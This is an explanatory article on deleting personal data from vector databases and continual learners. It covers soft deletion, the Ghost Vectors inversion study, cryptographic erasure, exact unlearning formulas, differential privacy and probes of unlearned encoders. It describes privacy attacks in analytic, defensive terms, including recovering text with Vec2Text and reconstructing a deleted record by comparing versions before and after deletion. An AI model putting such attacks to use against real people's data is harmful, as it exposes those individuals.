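Pinecone, a cloud service, never edits a stored file. Each change creates a new file, and the old one remains until a clean-up program called Janitor confirms that nothing still refers to it. Janitor runs every four hours on each part of the database and weekly across all of them, and a monthly scan looks for files that crashed processes left behind. These clean-ups cover only files no longer in use, so they cannot remove a deleted vector from a current file. When a customer deletes a whole index or namespace (a named part of an index), Pinecone keeps the data recoverable for 30 days.

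Chroma records changes in a write-ahead log before they reach its index file. Chroma Cookbook, a collection of guides to the database, lists separate commands for rebuilding the HNSW index and for clearing old entries from the log. An operator who rebuilds only the index may leave Alice's vector in the log.

### The Ghost Vectors experiment

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues tested what an intruder could recover after a soft deletion in *Ghost Vectors* (June 2026). They took 5,000 Wikipedia articles, cut each to 512 characters and embedded them with GTR-base. They loaded the vectors into ChromaDB, Weaviate and FAISS, a software library for vector search, and soft-deleted 10% of the vectors in each. They assumed the intruder could read the raw storage files and knew which encoder had produced the vectors.

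The result for ChromaDB is the clearest. Ordinary queries no longer returned the deleted records, but the researchers extracted all 500 vectors from the index file, each with a similarity above 0.999 to the original. The file may have been out of date, because Chroma by default writes its index to disk at a threshold of 1,000, and 500 deletions may not have triggered a new write. An intruder who copied the file at that moment would still get the vectors, but the experiment doesn't establish how long they would have stayed there.

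For FAISS, the researchers chose an index type that doesn't support deletion. Trying to remove entries raises an error, so all 5,000 vectors were still present. An application built on this index would have to hide deleted records itself and rebuild the index to remove them.

The researchers did not extract any deleted vectors from Weaviate because their tools could not read its storage format. They inferred that the vectors remained because the database grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. That growth would also occur if Weaviate had written tombstones but not yet run its clean-up. Disk size is weak evidence in any case. In the forum thread *Disk usage for weaviate and tombstone cleanup*, a user complains that disk space had not fallen, although a log from January 2025 records a completed clean-up of 162,375 tombstones.

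### How much text came back

The researchers ran Vec2Text, the attack that reconstructs text by repeated guessing, on the deleted vectors. They scored the results from 0 to 1 using ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap.

| Deleted records | ROUGE-L | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Wikipedia articles | 0.207 | – |
| 98 biographies of living people | 0.185 | 46.4% of places, 25.5% of names, 6.2% of organisations |
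| 1,000 invented clinical records | 0.085 | 65.0% of first names, 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses |
| 1,000 simulated patient histories | 0.290 | All markers of age and gender |
| 100 real intensive-care records | about 0.005 | – |

The score of 0.207 should be compared with the attack's baseline score on vectors containing no useful information. In another part of the study, the researchers added so much noise to the Wikipedia vectors that almost no similarity to the originals remained. The reconstructions still scored about 0.073, because Vec2Text produces fluent English from any input, and unrelated English texts share common words. The deleted vectors therefore raised the score by about 0.134 above this baseline.

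Chakraborttii and colleagues instead compare 0.207 with a "hard delete" score of exactly zero. They did not delete any vectors for this baseline. They encrypted them, discarded the key and ran the attack on the encrypted bytes. The zero probably comes from the number format. Each entry takes 32 bits, and one in every 256 random bit patterns stands for infinity or for "not a number". The chance that an encrypted vector of 768 entries contains at least one of these is

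$$1 - \left(\tfrac{255}{256}\right)^{768} \approx 0.95 ,$$

and Vec2Text cannot be expected to produce any text from such a vector.

The study reports that, on compressed indexes, the attack kept 93% of its score when each entry was rounded to eight bits, 78% with product quantization, a stronger compression method, and 59% with one bit per entry. Subtracting the noise score of 0.073 from all the scores lowers these figures to about 90%, 66% and 37%. Compression therefore protects somewhat better than the study suggests, but an index that stores only compressed vectors can still expose the text.

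ROUGE-L is a poor guide to whether someone can be identified. The invented clinical records scored only 0.085, yet the attack recovered half the surnames. To check that these were not lucky guesses, the researchers ran the attack on 200 random vectors. The output contained a person's name in 42% of cases, but never the surname of a patient in the test data. The researchers did not run this check for gender, which the attack got right in 73.4% of the clinical records and could often have guessed.

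A name recovered from a deleted biography may not have come from the deleted vector, since other articles may mention the same person. The researchers therefore picked the 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data. Vec2Text recovered at least one such detail from 9 of them. This is the study's best measure of what only the deleted vector could reveal, and it is much lower than the headline figures for names in clinical records. A better attack might recover more details, since the passages were several times longer than the 32 tokens at which Vec2Text works best, although its training on Wikipedia text will have helped it.

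On the real intensive-care records, the attack recovered almost nothing. After further training on medical texts, it scored 0.077, about the same as noise on Wikipedia. A broader search for candidate texts raised the score to 0.232, but only on a subset of records the researchers retained.

Chakraborttii and colleagues' test doesn't support their further conclusion that an attacker need not know the victim's encoder. They used three other encoders to measure how similar texts reconstructed from GTR-base vectors were to the originals, which shows only that the encoders give consistent similarity scores. When they ran the attack on vectors from an OpenAI encoder, it scored 0.020. An attacker without the victim's encoder would need a different attack, such as ALGEN.

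The attack takes little computing time for someone who has the right encoder. A single round of guessing took 31 milliseconds per record and reached 98% of the final score, so one graphics processor could work through a million deleted records in under nine hours.

### Faces and tissue samples

The researchers repeated the test with 4,324 photos of 158 people, embedded with CLIP, a general-purpose image encoder. They deleted 158 of the photos, then assigned each deleted vector to a person by looking at the five most similar vectors still in the index. This identified the right person 99% of the time, compared with 0.6% for guessing.

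The method worked only because the index still contained labelled photos of the same people. If Alice asks for erasure and the operator soft-deletes every photo of her, no live vector carries her name, so an intruder would need a photo of her from elsewhere to identify the deleted vectors. Such photos are often easy to find. The 99% result shows that a face vector is as recognisable after soft deletion as before, but not that the database alone would reveal whose face it is.

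In the same way, the researchers correctly sorted 50 deleted images of tissue samples into two tissue types; guessing would have been right half the time. They could not tell the classes apart in a set of chest X-rays, although those vectors were also still stored.

### Encrypting a vector and destroying the key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose giving each user an encryption key. When a user asks for erasure, the system encrypts their vectors with their key, destroys the key and creates a new one for any data they add later. It also signs a record of the erasure that an auditor can check. Encrypting 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds and encrypting 5,000 took 25 milliseconds, whereas rebuilding the index took 2.25 seconds. The researchers also argue mathematically that nobody can read anything from the encrypted vectors without breaking AES, a standard encryption method. This argument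 covers future attacks as well as Vec2Text, provided the key is really gone.

Destroying the key raises the same problem as deleting the data, on a smaller scale. The prototype keeps its records in SQLite, a simple database that marks deleted rows as free space without overwriting them. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that a deleted key could be recovered from this space. They recommend keeping keys in dedicated hardware or overwriting them with zeros before deletion. A key can also survive in a backup of the key store. NIST's draft requires the operator to erase every copy of the key. For keys held in software, it advises against relying on key destruction alone unless the operator is confident that every copy has been erased. The final version, released in September (NIST, 2025), adds guidance on zeroing keys and on when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

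Encryption also leaves the node and its links in the graph, but the node's position becomes meaningless. A search that used to pass through it may go in the wrong direction or miss a vector it would have reached through that node. In the study, searches found 90.4% of the ten nearest vectors after encryption, down from 100%. Part of that drop may be harmless, because if the scoring still counted deleted records as correct answers, deleting a tenth of the records would by itself lower the result by about ten percentage points. Repairing the links around the node, or rebuilding the index later, would remove the effect on searches.

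An ordinary soft-deleted node also affects searches. In a separate test with 1,000 vectors, FAISS made as many distance calculations after soft deletion as before it. Between soft deletion and true deletion, 95% of the result sets differed. The researchers placed their test queries very close to the deleted vectors, where a missing node matters most, so ordinary searches would change much less.

### Copies made before the deletion

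Chakraborttii and colleagues object that after an index is rebuilt, an intruder who copied it beforehand can still reconstruct the text. For that reason, their comparison gives a rebuilt index the full score of 0.207, while the encrypted index gets zero. But an earlier copy defeats their own method just as completely, because the index needs unencrypted vectors to calculate distances and they stay unencrypted until the deletion request. The paper acknowledges that vectors extracted before then remain readable. On the live disk, encrypting Alice's vectors and immediately discarding the key achieves about as much as overwriting them with random numbers.

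NIST's draft advises against cryptographic erasure if an operator stored sensitive data on a device and then turned on encryption without first wiping the device. Unencrypted copies may survive in spare cells, backups or other places that the encryption never reached.

Cryptographic erasure becomes much more useful if the operator encrypts each person's vectors with a separate key before first writing them to disk. Every backup and checkpoint then contains only encrypted vectors, and destroying Alice's key makes hers unreadable in all of them at once, including archives that the operator cannot edit. Searching still requires unencrypted vectors, so the operator would have to build the index in memory and avoid saving it to disk unencrypted. This slows restarts, and the rebuild times for very large indexes suggest that it may be impractical for them.

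The keys also need backups, since losing them would make everyone's data unreadable. If the key backups are stored with the vector backups, or kept for as long, restoring both brings back Alice's key together with her data. The operator therefore has to store the key backups separately and delete her key from them soon after her request. Even then, anyone who copied her unencrypted vector from the running system still has it.

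## Removing one person from class averages and feature matrices

After the clinic deletes Alice's embedding from its index, replay buffer and backups, her contribution remains in every average and matrix computed from it. The clinic can often subtract her contribution, which works when the stored statistic is a sum with one term per record and each term depends only on that record.

### Class averages

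A prototype is a sum divided by a count. If $m$ is the average of $n$ embeddings and $f$ is the one to delete, the new prototype is

$$m' = \frac{n\,m - f}{n-1}.$$

For example, the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) average to (2/3, 2/3). Removing (1, 1) gives (1/2, 1/2), the average of the other two. The operator can do this only if it kept the count $n$, because the average alone doesn't show how much weight one record had.

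The same subtraction works for measures of spread. *Online Analytic Exemplar-Free Continual Learning with Large Models for Imbalanced Autonomous Driving* (Zhuang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps a count, an average embedding and an average of the squared entries for each class, and calculates the spread from them. An operator can remove a record from both averages with the formula above, using the squared entries of $f$ in place of $f$ for the second.

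Small classes need care because a prototype may be, or become, a single person's embedding. In a face gallery with one photo per person, each prototype is already that person's embedding, so the operator has to delete the whole entry. If a class contains only Alice and Bob, with one embedding each, removing Alice's leaves Bob's embedding as the prototype.

Some summaries are not sums of this kind, so subtraction cannot fully remove a person from them. If a prototype is the real example nearest to a cluster centre and that example is Alice's, the operator must choose a replacement from data it may no longer have. Cluster centres are averages, but each record's cluster assignment depends on all the records. Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* that refitting clusters after removing a single record can change every assignment. Subtracting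 Alice from her own cluster corrects its centre, but her data still affects the boundaries between clusters.

Averages that fade over time also complicate removal, because the operator has to know when a record was added to subtract the right amount. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) describes a learner that multiplies its stored matrix by a constant factor before adding each new batch. With a factor of 0.6, a record added five batches ago has about 8% of its original weight.

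### Removing a record from a least-squares classifier

Class averages are not enough to correct a least-squares classifier. Quan, Wu and Montana (2026), in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*, show that the classifier also depends on products between the entries of each embedding, which an average does not preserve. The feature matrix $G$ contains the sums of these products, and the classifier formula given earlier combines it with a second sum, $H$:

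$$W=(G+\gamma I)^{-1}H,\qquad H=\sum_j f_j^{\top}y_j .$$

Each record contributes one term to each sum. To delete a record with embedding $f$ and label $y$, the operator subtracts $f^{\top}f$ from $G$ and $f^{\top}y$ from $H$, then solves for $W$ again.

Analytic Continual Unlearning, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, reaches the same result from the stored inverse $T=(G+\gamma I)^{-1}$ and the classifier $W$. For one record, their update simplifies to

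$$T' = T+\frac{T f^{\top} f\,T}{1-f\,T f^{\top}},\qquad W' = W + T' f^{\top}\,(fW-y).$$

The formula for $T'$ is a standard identity for updating an inverse. The formula for $W'$ follows from rewriting the new label sum:

$$H-f^{\top}y=(G+\gamma I)W-f^{\top}y=(G'+\gamma I)W+f^{\top}(fW-y),$$

where $G'$ is the matrix after deletion. Multiplying by $T'$ gives $W'$.

The term $fW$ is the classifier's prediction for Alice's record, so $fW-y$ is its error on that record. If the error is zero, deleting the record changes the stored matrix but not the classifier. In that case, the classifier alone can't show whether the operator removed her record from the matrix.

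### A worked example

Take $\gamma=1$ and the three embeddings from above, with labels 1, 0 and 1. Then $H=(2,1)$, and the regularised matrix and classifier are

$$G+I=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\left(\tfrac58,\tfrac18\right).$$

Alice's record is the third, with $f=(1,1)$ and $y=1$. The classifier's answer for it is $5/8+1/8=3/4$, so the error is $-1/4$. The update for the inverse gives

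$$T'=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

and therefore

$$W'=\left(\tfrac58,\tfrac18\right)-\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right)=\left(\tfrac12,0\right).$$

Retraining on the first two records gives the same result. Their regularised matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and their label sum is (1, 0), so the classifier is (1/2, 0).

### Speed and accuracy in tests

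Huang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photos in 10 and 100 classes. They used separate images for tuning the encoder, continual learning and testing, and drew all deletion requests from the continual-learning images. The updated classifier had exactly the same weights as the retrained reference, and therefore the same accuracy and the same result under a membership inference test. The mathematics guarantees this outcome, so the experiment is mainly a check of the implementation.

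Of the other methods compared, only NegGrad also did not need the retained set. It trains the model to do worse on the deleted images. After 25 requests on CIFAR-10, the model's test accuracy differed by 20 percentage points from that of the retrained reference.

Analytic Continual Unlearning deleted 10,000 CIFAR-100 images in 12.68 seconds over 25 requests and in 18.16 seconds over 50. NegGrad+, a variant of NegGrad that also uses the retained set, took 815 and 2,769 seconds. Retraining from scratch would have taken about an hour and a half per request. The comparison with retraining somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because an operator who had kept all the embeddings could solve the least-squares problem again without training a network.

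Removing a whole class took longer, but still less than 15 seconds for 25 classes. The operator has to store a separate matrix for every class to do this, and each matrix summarises fewer people.

Quan and colleagues extend the approach to several organisations that train one classifier without pooling their records. Each organisation computes its own embeddings and sends only the sums to a server, which adds or subtracts them. Because the order of additions and subtractions doesn't matter, the classifier depends only on which records remain. On four datasets, it matched central retraining to within a relative difference of $10^{-9}$. The difference comes from rounding, which can build up when a system updates an inverse many times. They recommend recomputing the inverse from the sums when the update becomes unstable, so the operator should keep the sums as well.

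### What exactness assumes

The result is exact only for a given encoder, so any influence that Alice's scan had on the encoder remains in the corrected sums. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning the encoder on images that nobody later asked to delete.

Tavory and colleagues build their system around this condition. It sorts embeddings into bins and stores counts and sums of label errors for each bin. One version, QSS-L, uses all the records to define the bins. Subtraction removes Alice's label exactly, but her embedding still affects where the bins lie. Another version, QSS-E, defines the bins from a small sample, 0.5% of the records in the tests, and can completely remove anyone outside that sample. Removing someone in the sample requires a full rebuild, and a continual learner may no longer have the data to do that.

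Restricting the sample lowers accuracy somewhat. On 11 of 15 datasets, QSS-L's accuracy came within two percentage points of SISA's. SISA is an exact method that retrains on part of the data after each deletion. On tasks with few classes, QSS-L was also between 4 and 483 times faster on average, including the time for occasional rebuilds.

To delete a record, the operator also needs the record itself or its embedding. If the clinic has discarded the scan, Alice has to supply it, and the clinic has to process it exactly as before. A resized or recompressed copy may produce a slightly different embedding, and subtracting that embedding would not remove her contribution exactly. Quan and colleagues suggest storing the embedding when the record arrives. But stored embeddings are vulnerable to inversion, so keeping them to make deletion easier increases the privacy risk for everyone who never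 requests it. Encrypting each stored embedding with its own key would limit this risk.

The formula does not check whether the record was ever part of the sum. In the worked example, subtracting (1, 1) a second time gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has no inverse, so the mistake is obvious. In a large dataset, a repeated or mistaken deletion could go through and distort the classifier without an error message. The operator therefore needs a log of which records it has added and subtracted.

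Finally, the record must no longer influence any other part of the system. The driving system of Zhuang, Fang and colleagues samples artificial embeddings for rare classes from its stored averages and spreads, then uses them to build the classifier that makes its predictions. After correcting the sums, the operator must therefore also sample new artificial embeddings and rebuild that classifier.

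A similar problem arises when one classifier learns from the errors of another, as in *DS-AL* (Zhuang, He and colleagues, 2024). Bob's error depends on the main classifier, which depends on Alice's record. Subtracting only Alice's own term from the correcting classifier's sums leaves her effect on Bob's term. Tavory and colleagues also use a chain of corrections, but they store how many records each pair of bins has in common, so the system can recompute the whole chain after a deletion.

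### Comparing versions from before and after

Exact subtraction creates a new risk for the person who asked for it. In the worked example, the matrices from before and after the deletion differ by

$$G-G'=f^{\top}f=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal contains the squares of the entries of $f$, and the other positions show which entries share a sign, so the embedding must be (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The label sum shows that it is (1, 1), since $H-H'=(2,1)-(1,0)=(1,1)$. When a system has many classes, $H$ usually has one column for each, and only the column for Alice's class changes. Anyone who compares the two versions then learns her embedding and her class, which may be a diagnosis. They can then use inversion to reconstruct her record.

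Storing only $T$ and $W$ does not prevent this, because anyone with them can calculate $G$ and $H$. Huang and colleagues' argument that nobody can fully reconstruct the dataset applies to a single version, since many different datasets give the same matrix and classifier. Comparing two versions that differ by one record leaves hardly any ambiguity, and the earlier version can come from an old backup.

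Deleting several people at once offers some protection. If ten people are deleted from a feature matrix built from 768-entry embeddings, the difference between the old and new matrices normally reveals only the ten-dimensional space that contains their embeddings. An attacker who has a photo of Alice and the encoder can still test whether her embedding lies in that space, which an unrelated embedding would almost never do. If she is the only person deleted from her class, the change in $H$ still reveals her embedding directly.

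In the system of Quan and colleagues, the server doesn't need an old version, because a hospital that deletes one record sends the server that record's contribution. In the faster variant, the hospital sends a compressed form of the deleted embeddings, which for a single record is the embedding itself, up to sign. For the other variant, Quan and colleagues mention secure aggregation as an option, which would show the server only the total across hospitals. If Alice's deletion is the only one in the round, that total is still her contribution.

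An attacker may need only the published classifier, from before and after the deletion. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack that accurately recovers a deleted record from the two sets of weights of a linear regression. The attack also applies to a linear layer on top of a pre-trained network. In the same study, membership inference had at most trivial success against linear models trained on tabular data. Deletion can therefore expose someone whom the original model protected reasonably well.

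The update formula helps to explain this. Multiplying the change in the classifier by the new regularised matrix gives

$$(G'+\gamma I)(W'-W)=f^{\top}(fW-y),$$

which is the deleted embedding times a number. In the worked example it is (−1/4, −1/4). An attacker without the matrix could try to estimate it from similar public data. The unknown multiplier matters little for recognising a face, since many systems compare only the directions of embeddings.

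Classifiers that give each new record the label of its nearest stored example can reveal even more. In *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022), an attacker who can only query such a classifier before and after a deletion can recover the entire deleted record.

### When a deletion exposes someone else

Alice may accept a risk to her own data, but deleting it can also expose the data of people who did not request deletion. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) give the median as a simple example in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. If five salaries are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, the published median is 50. After the system deletes the salary of 70, it publishes the lower of the two middle values, 40, which is another person's salary.

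They also demonstrate the problem with cluster centres. Their attacker controls some of the points on a line, which a program has sorted into two clusters. Deleting a point at the far right moves the right-hand centre to the left, and the boundary moves with it. Another person's point may then switch clusters. If exactly one point switches, and the left cluster previously had $m$ points, the switched point is

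$$x=m\,c-(m-1)\,c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are the left-hand centres before and after. The attacker can usually work out $m$ from the way both centres moved. In simulations this exposed several points that the attacker did not control.

This attack depends on sorting the points into clusters again after each deletion. A continual learner that has discarded its embeddings cannot re-sort them. If it subtracts Alice's point from a fixed cluster, no one else's point changes cluster, but her influence on the cluster boundaries remains.

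The main proof by Cohen and colleagues uses an artificial task. A system has to answer a fixed list of counting questions about a secret dataset, one batch at a time. The number of marker records in the data determines which batch it answers. An attacker plants the markers, then deletes them gradually to receive one batch after another. A single batch can include enough noise to protect everyone, but all the batches together let the attacker reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The number of markers has to grow with the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

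The proof covers any method that keeps solving this task accurately after each deletion, including retraining from scratch. Matching the retrained reference therefore does not guarantee privacy for the people who remain, although the proof does not show that ordinary classifiers leak this much.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a separate requirement, which they call undeleted-safe. Let $A(D)$ be the first output, and $r_1,\dots,r_k$ the records deleted later. A simulator that sees only these must be able to imitate every later output:

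$$\mathrm{Sim}\big(A(D),r_1,\dots,r_k\big)\approx\big(A(D),\,A(D,r_1),\,\dots,\,A(D,r_1,\dots,r_k)\big).$$

An attacker then learns nothing about the remaining people from later outputs beyond what follows from the first output and the deleted records. Stronger versions of the definition let the attacker choose each deletion after seeing the previous output.

Exact sums meet this requirement because anyone with the first sum and the deleted records can calculate every later sum. Analytic Continual Unlearning also meets it if the first output includes both $T$ and $W$.

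Publishing only the classifier can break the requirement. Suppose $\gamma=1$ and each embedding is a single number. Alice's embedding and label are both 1. Bob's embedding and label are either 1 and 1/2, or 2 and 1. In both cases $W=1/2$. After Alice's deletion, $W$ is 1/4 in the first case and 2/5 in the second, so the new classifier reveals which of the two possible records is Bob's. Keeping the matrix secret protects information at first, but each deletion can release some of it.

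The definition assumes that the attacker may know the deleted records, and it gives Alice no protection. It also counts the class with only Alice and Bob as safe, because anyone who knows Alice's embedding could already have worked out Bob's from the average. But for someone who doesn't know Alice's embedding, the deletion reveals Bob's for the first time.

### Adding noise to the sums

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any published result. A procedure $A$ satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

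$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Smaller values mean stronger protection. For sums, a system usually achieves this by adding random noise.

Cohen and colleagues suggest adding noise once, before the first release, and then subtracting deleted records exactly. This protects the people who remain, and the error does not grow with the number of deletions. But every version contains the same noise, so comparing the versions before and after Alice's deletion cancels it and leaves her record as exposed as before. Protecting her as well requires noise that covers the whole series of releases, and the error must then grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of deletions.

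Störk applies differential privacy to a feature matrix that a continual learner uses in place of a replay buffer. The learner draws artificial embeddings from the matrix and labels them with its earlier classifier. In a test without added noise, training on these embeddings prevented forgetting about as well as replaying real records. With noise set for $\varepsilon=8$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, a matrix computed from 600 records preserved the main directions of the embeddings with a fidelity of 0.99, and a membership inference attack did no better than guessing. Störk found that with few records, the matrix could not have a formal guarantee and still be useful.

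If embeddings have a length of at most 1, replacing one of $n$ records changes the average feature matrix by at most $2/n$, and the noise must be scaled to that limit. With Störk's parameters, the standard deviation of the noise is about 0.6 times the limit, or 0.002 per entry for 600 records and 0.2 for six. The diagonal entries of the whole matrix add up to at most 1, so noise of 0.2 per entry overwhelms the matrix.

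Even 600 records may be too few for long embeddings. With 768 entries, the average diagonal value is at most about 0.0013, which is below the noise. The main directions can survive the noise only if a few of them account for most of the variation in the embeddings. The formal guarantee is also weak, since $e^8$ is nearly 3,000. The failed attack is encouraging, but a better one might succeed.

Tavory and colleagues encounter the same limit when they add noise to their bins to protect labels. For a given level of protection, the noise variance must be inversely proportional to the number of records in the smallest occupied bin.

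A person's privacy depends on the number of people in the dataset, not the number of records. The blood-cell dataset mentioned earlier has 592 training images, close to Störk's 600, but they come from only six patients. If each patient contributed about the same number of images, replacing one patient's images could change the average matrix by up to a third. Protecting a patient rather than a single image would take about as much noise as protecting one record in a dataset of six.

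## What unlearning leaves in the encoder and in other people's embeddings

If the clinic also trained its encoder on Alice's scan, subtracting her record from a matrix doesn't remove her influence on the encoder's weights, which isn't stored as a single term that can be subtracted. Retraining the encoder without her scan would remove it, but retraining takes a long time and requires the other patients' scans, which the clinic may no longer have. The alternative is to use approximate methods, which briefly adjust the trained weights and stop when the model's answers look right.

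### Forgetting at the output alone

An image classifier consists of an encoder $h$ and a final layer with one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. For an image $x$, it computes the score $w_k \cdot h(x)$ for every class and picks the class with the highest score. An unlearning method can stop the classifier from recognising class $k$ by changing the encoder so that the embeddings no longer distinguish that class, or by changing only $w_k$.

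Most unlearning methods are designed to change the model's outputs and do not require its embeddings to change. NegGrad+ raises the error on the deleted images while keeping it low on the retained ones. Random labelling trains the model to give wrong answers for the deleted images, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for those images. SCRUB trains the model to match the original model's outputs on retained data and diverge from them on deleted data. UNSIR uses specially designed noise to impair the model's performance on the deleted class, then uses retained data to restore its performance on the other classes.

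Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, explain why changing the last layer is enough. After long training, the embeddings of each class gather tightly around their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and each weight vector points in the same direction as its class average. Researchers call this neural collapse. With three classes in a plane, the averages are 120 degrees apart:

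$$\mu_1=(1,\,0),\qquad \mu_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \mu_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

and $w_k=\mu_k$. To delete the third class, replace $w_3$ with $-\mu_3$. An image of that class now scores −1 for its own class and −1/2 for each of the others, so the model never gives the right answer. An image of the first class scores 1 for its own class, −1/2 for the second and 1/2 for the third, so the model still gets it right. The encoder is exactly as it was.

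Gao and colleagues prove that if the class averages stay fixed, NegGrad leaves the deleted class with the weight vector $-(1-\gamma)\mu_k$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and turns the other classes' weight vectors slightly towards $\mu_k$. They also ran seven unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 twice, first changing the whole network and then only the final layer. When they deleted one class, changing only the final layer brought the accuracy on that class to 0.01% or less with every method. With six of the seven, it also preserved the other classes better than changing the whole network did.

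Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, built a method to expose the same weakness. They froze the encoder and trained the final layer to match the original model's outputs with the deleted class ruled out, which took 6.2 seconds. Of the six methods compared, theirs came closest to the retrained reference in a membership inference test and second closest in output probabilities, even though it left the encoder unchanged.

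Even a perfect match at the output would not show what the embeddings contain, as Yong, Ong and Chan (2026)
 prove briefly in *Erased, but Not Gone*. If the final layer's output does not depend on some direction in the embedding, adding any amount in that direction changes the embedding without changing any of the answers.

### What a linear probe recovers

To test what an unlearned model retains before its final layer, researchers freeze the encoder and train a linear probe on its embeddings of all the images, including the deleted ones with their true labels. They then measure how often the probe correctly classifies images from the deleted class.

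Gao and colleagues used random labelling to delete one CIFAR-10 class from a model. The model then classified none of that class's images correctly, but a probe on its encoder classified 92.5% correctly, compared with 94.0% for a probe on the original encoder. The model's accuracy on the class fell to zero within the first few steps of unlearning, while the probe's barely changed throughout.

Yong and colleagues found the same pattern with other methods. SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most for the deleted data, and Amnesiac both reached 0% at the output, but probes recovered 70.2% and 74.7%. Probes recovered 83.4% after POUR-P, a method meant to act on the embeddings. Jeon and colleagues trained a new final layer on only 2% of the data, and it still recognised the deleted class more than 82% of the time for three of the methods.

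### A network that never saw the class

These scores don't yet show that anything remains of the deleted data. An encoder trained on ships, trucks and birds learns about edges, textures and shapes, and can place aeroplanes in a group of their own without having seen one. The probe then learns the name of that group from the labelled aeroplanes in its own training set. A high score is therefore evidence that something remains only if it exceeds the score of the retrained reference.

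The table shows Gao and colleagues' results as the percentage of deleted-class images that a probe recognised. The last column gives the range across the unlearning methods NegGrad+, random labelling, SalUn, SCRUB and UNSIR. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photos in 200 classes.

| Deleted classes | Original encoder | Retrained reference | Five unlearned encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 67.1 to 92.6 |
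| CIFAR-10, 3 of 10 | 94.0 | 67.3 | 70.6 to 90.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | 75.0 | 85.2 | 67.2 to 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 of 100 | 75.9 | 60.9 | 62.3 to 72.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 of 200 | 60.8 | 46.4 | 55.6 to 61.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 | 66.1 | 30.4 | 54.7 to 61.1 |

The objection explains a large part of the scores. On a single CIFAR-10 class, an encoder that never saw the class scores 77.4%, and two of the five methods score lower. On a single CIFAR-100 class, such an encoder scores higher than the original encoder, and there is no sign of residue. That test has only 100 images of the class, so the result may be partly due to chance.

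However, some information about the deleted data does remain. In 23 of the 30 combinations of method and setting, the probe scored higher on the unlearned encoder than on the reference. The gap was widest when the operator deleted the most classes. With 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes deleted, the probe scored at least 24 points above the reference for every method.

The other two studies had similar results. In the tests by Yong and colleagues, the reference scored 45.1%. SSD and Amnesiac scored 25 and 30 points higher, while SCRUB scored nearly the same as the reference, at 46.0%. In the test with 2% of the data, the reference scored at most 41%, half the score of the worst methods.

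References differ widely between studies. Yong and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used the same photos and the same type of network, yet one reference scored 45% and the other 77%. Yong and colleagues started from a network already trained on CIFAR-100 and trained their probe for only ten passes over the data. A probe score from one study therefore can't be judged against another study's reference, and an operator who wants to use a probe has to train its own reference.

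The objection is nearly decisive for face encoders. The encoder in Apple's Photos app can distinguish people whose photos it wasn't trained on, so a probe would recognise Alice whether or not the encoder had been trained on hers.

### Measuring what is left

Jeon and colleagues build the retrained reference into the measurement itself. Let $Y$ be 1 if an image belongs to the deleted class and 0 otherwise, and let $Z_\ell$ be the output of layer $\ell$. The mutual information $I(Z_\ell;Y)$ states how much the layer's output reveals about $Y$. To estimate it, they freeze the network up to layer $\ell$ and train a fresh copy of the remaining layers to match each output with the right value of $Y$. Their Information Difference Index compares the unlearned model (u), the original (o) and the retrained reference (r):

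$$\mathrm{IDI}=\frac{\sum_\ell \big(I(Z_\ell^{(u)};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{(r)};Y)\big)}{\sum_\ell \big(I(Z_\ell^{(o)};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{(r)};Y)\big)} .$$

An index of 0 means that the unlearned model's layers reveal as much about the class as those of the retrained reference, and 1 means as much as those of the original. Suppose the sums over the layers are 0.6 bits for the original, 0.3 for the reference and 0.5 for the unlearned model. The index is (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.6 − 0.3), or about 0.67, so about two thirds of the removable information remains.

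The results vary widely from one dataset to the next. ImageNet is a collection of over a million photos in 1,000 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 class deleted | CIFAR-100, 1 class deleted | ImageNet, 5 classes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| SalUn | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| SCRUB | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Further training on retained data | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.10 |

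SCRUB looks nearly perfect in the first column, but its index was 0.91 when Jeon and colleagues used a different type of network on the same CIFAR-10 photos. An operator can't assume that a method will work as well on their own data and network as it did on someone else's.

A method can also get a low index by ruining the encoder. A network with random weights, which recognises nothing, scored −1.28 on CIFAR-10. The index is therefore informative only alongside the accuracy on retained data.

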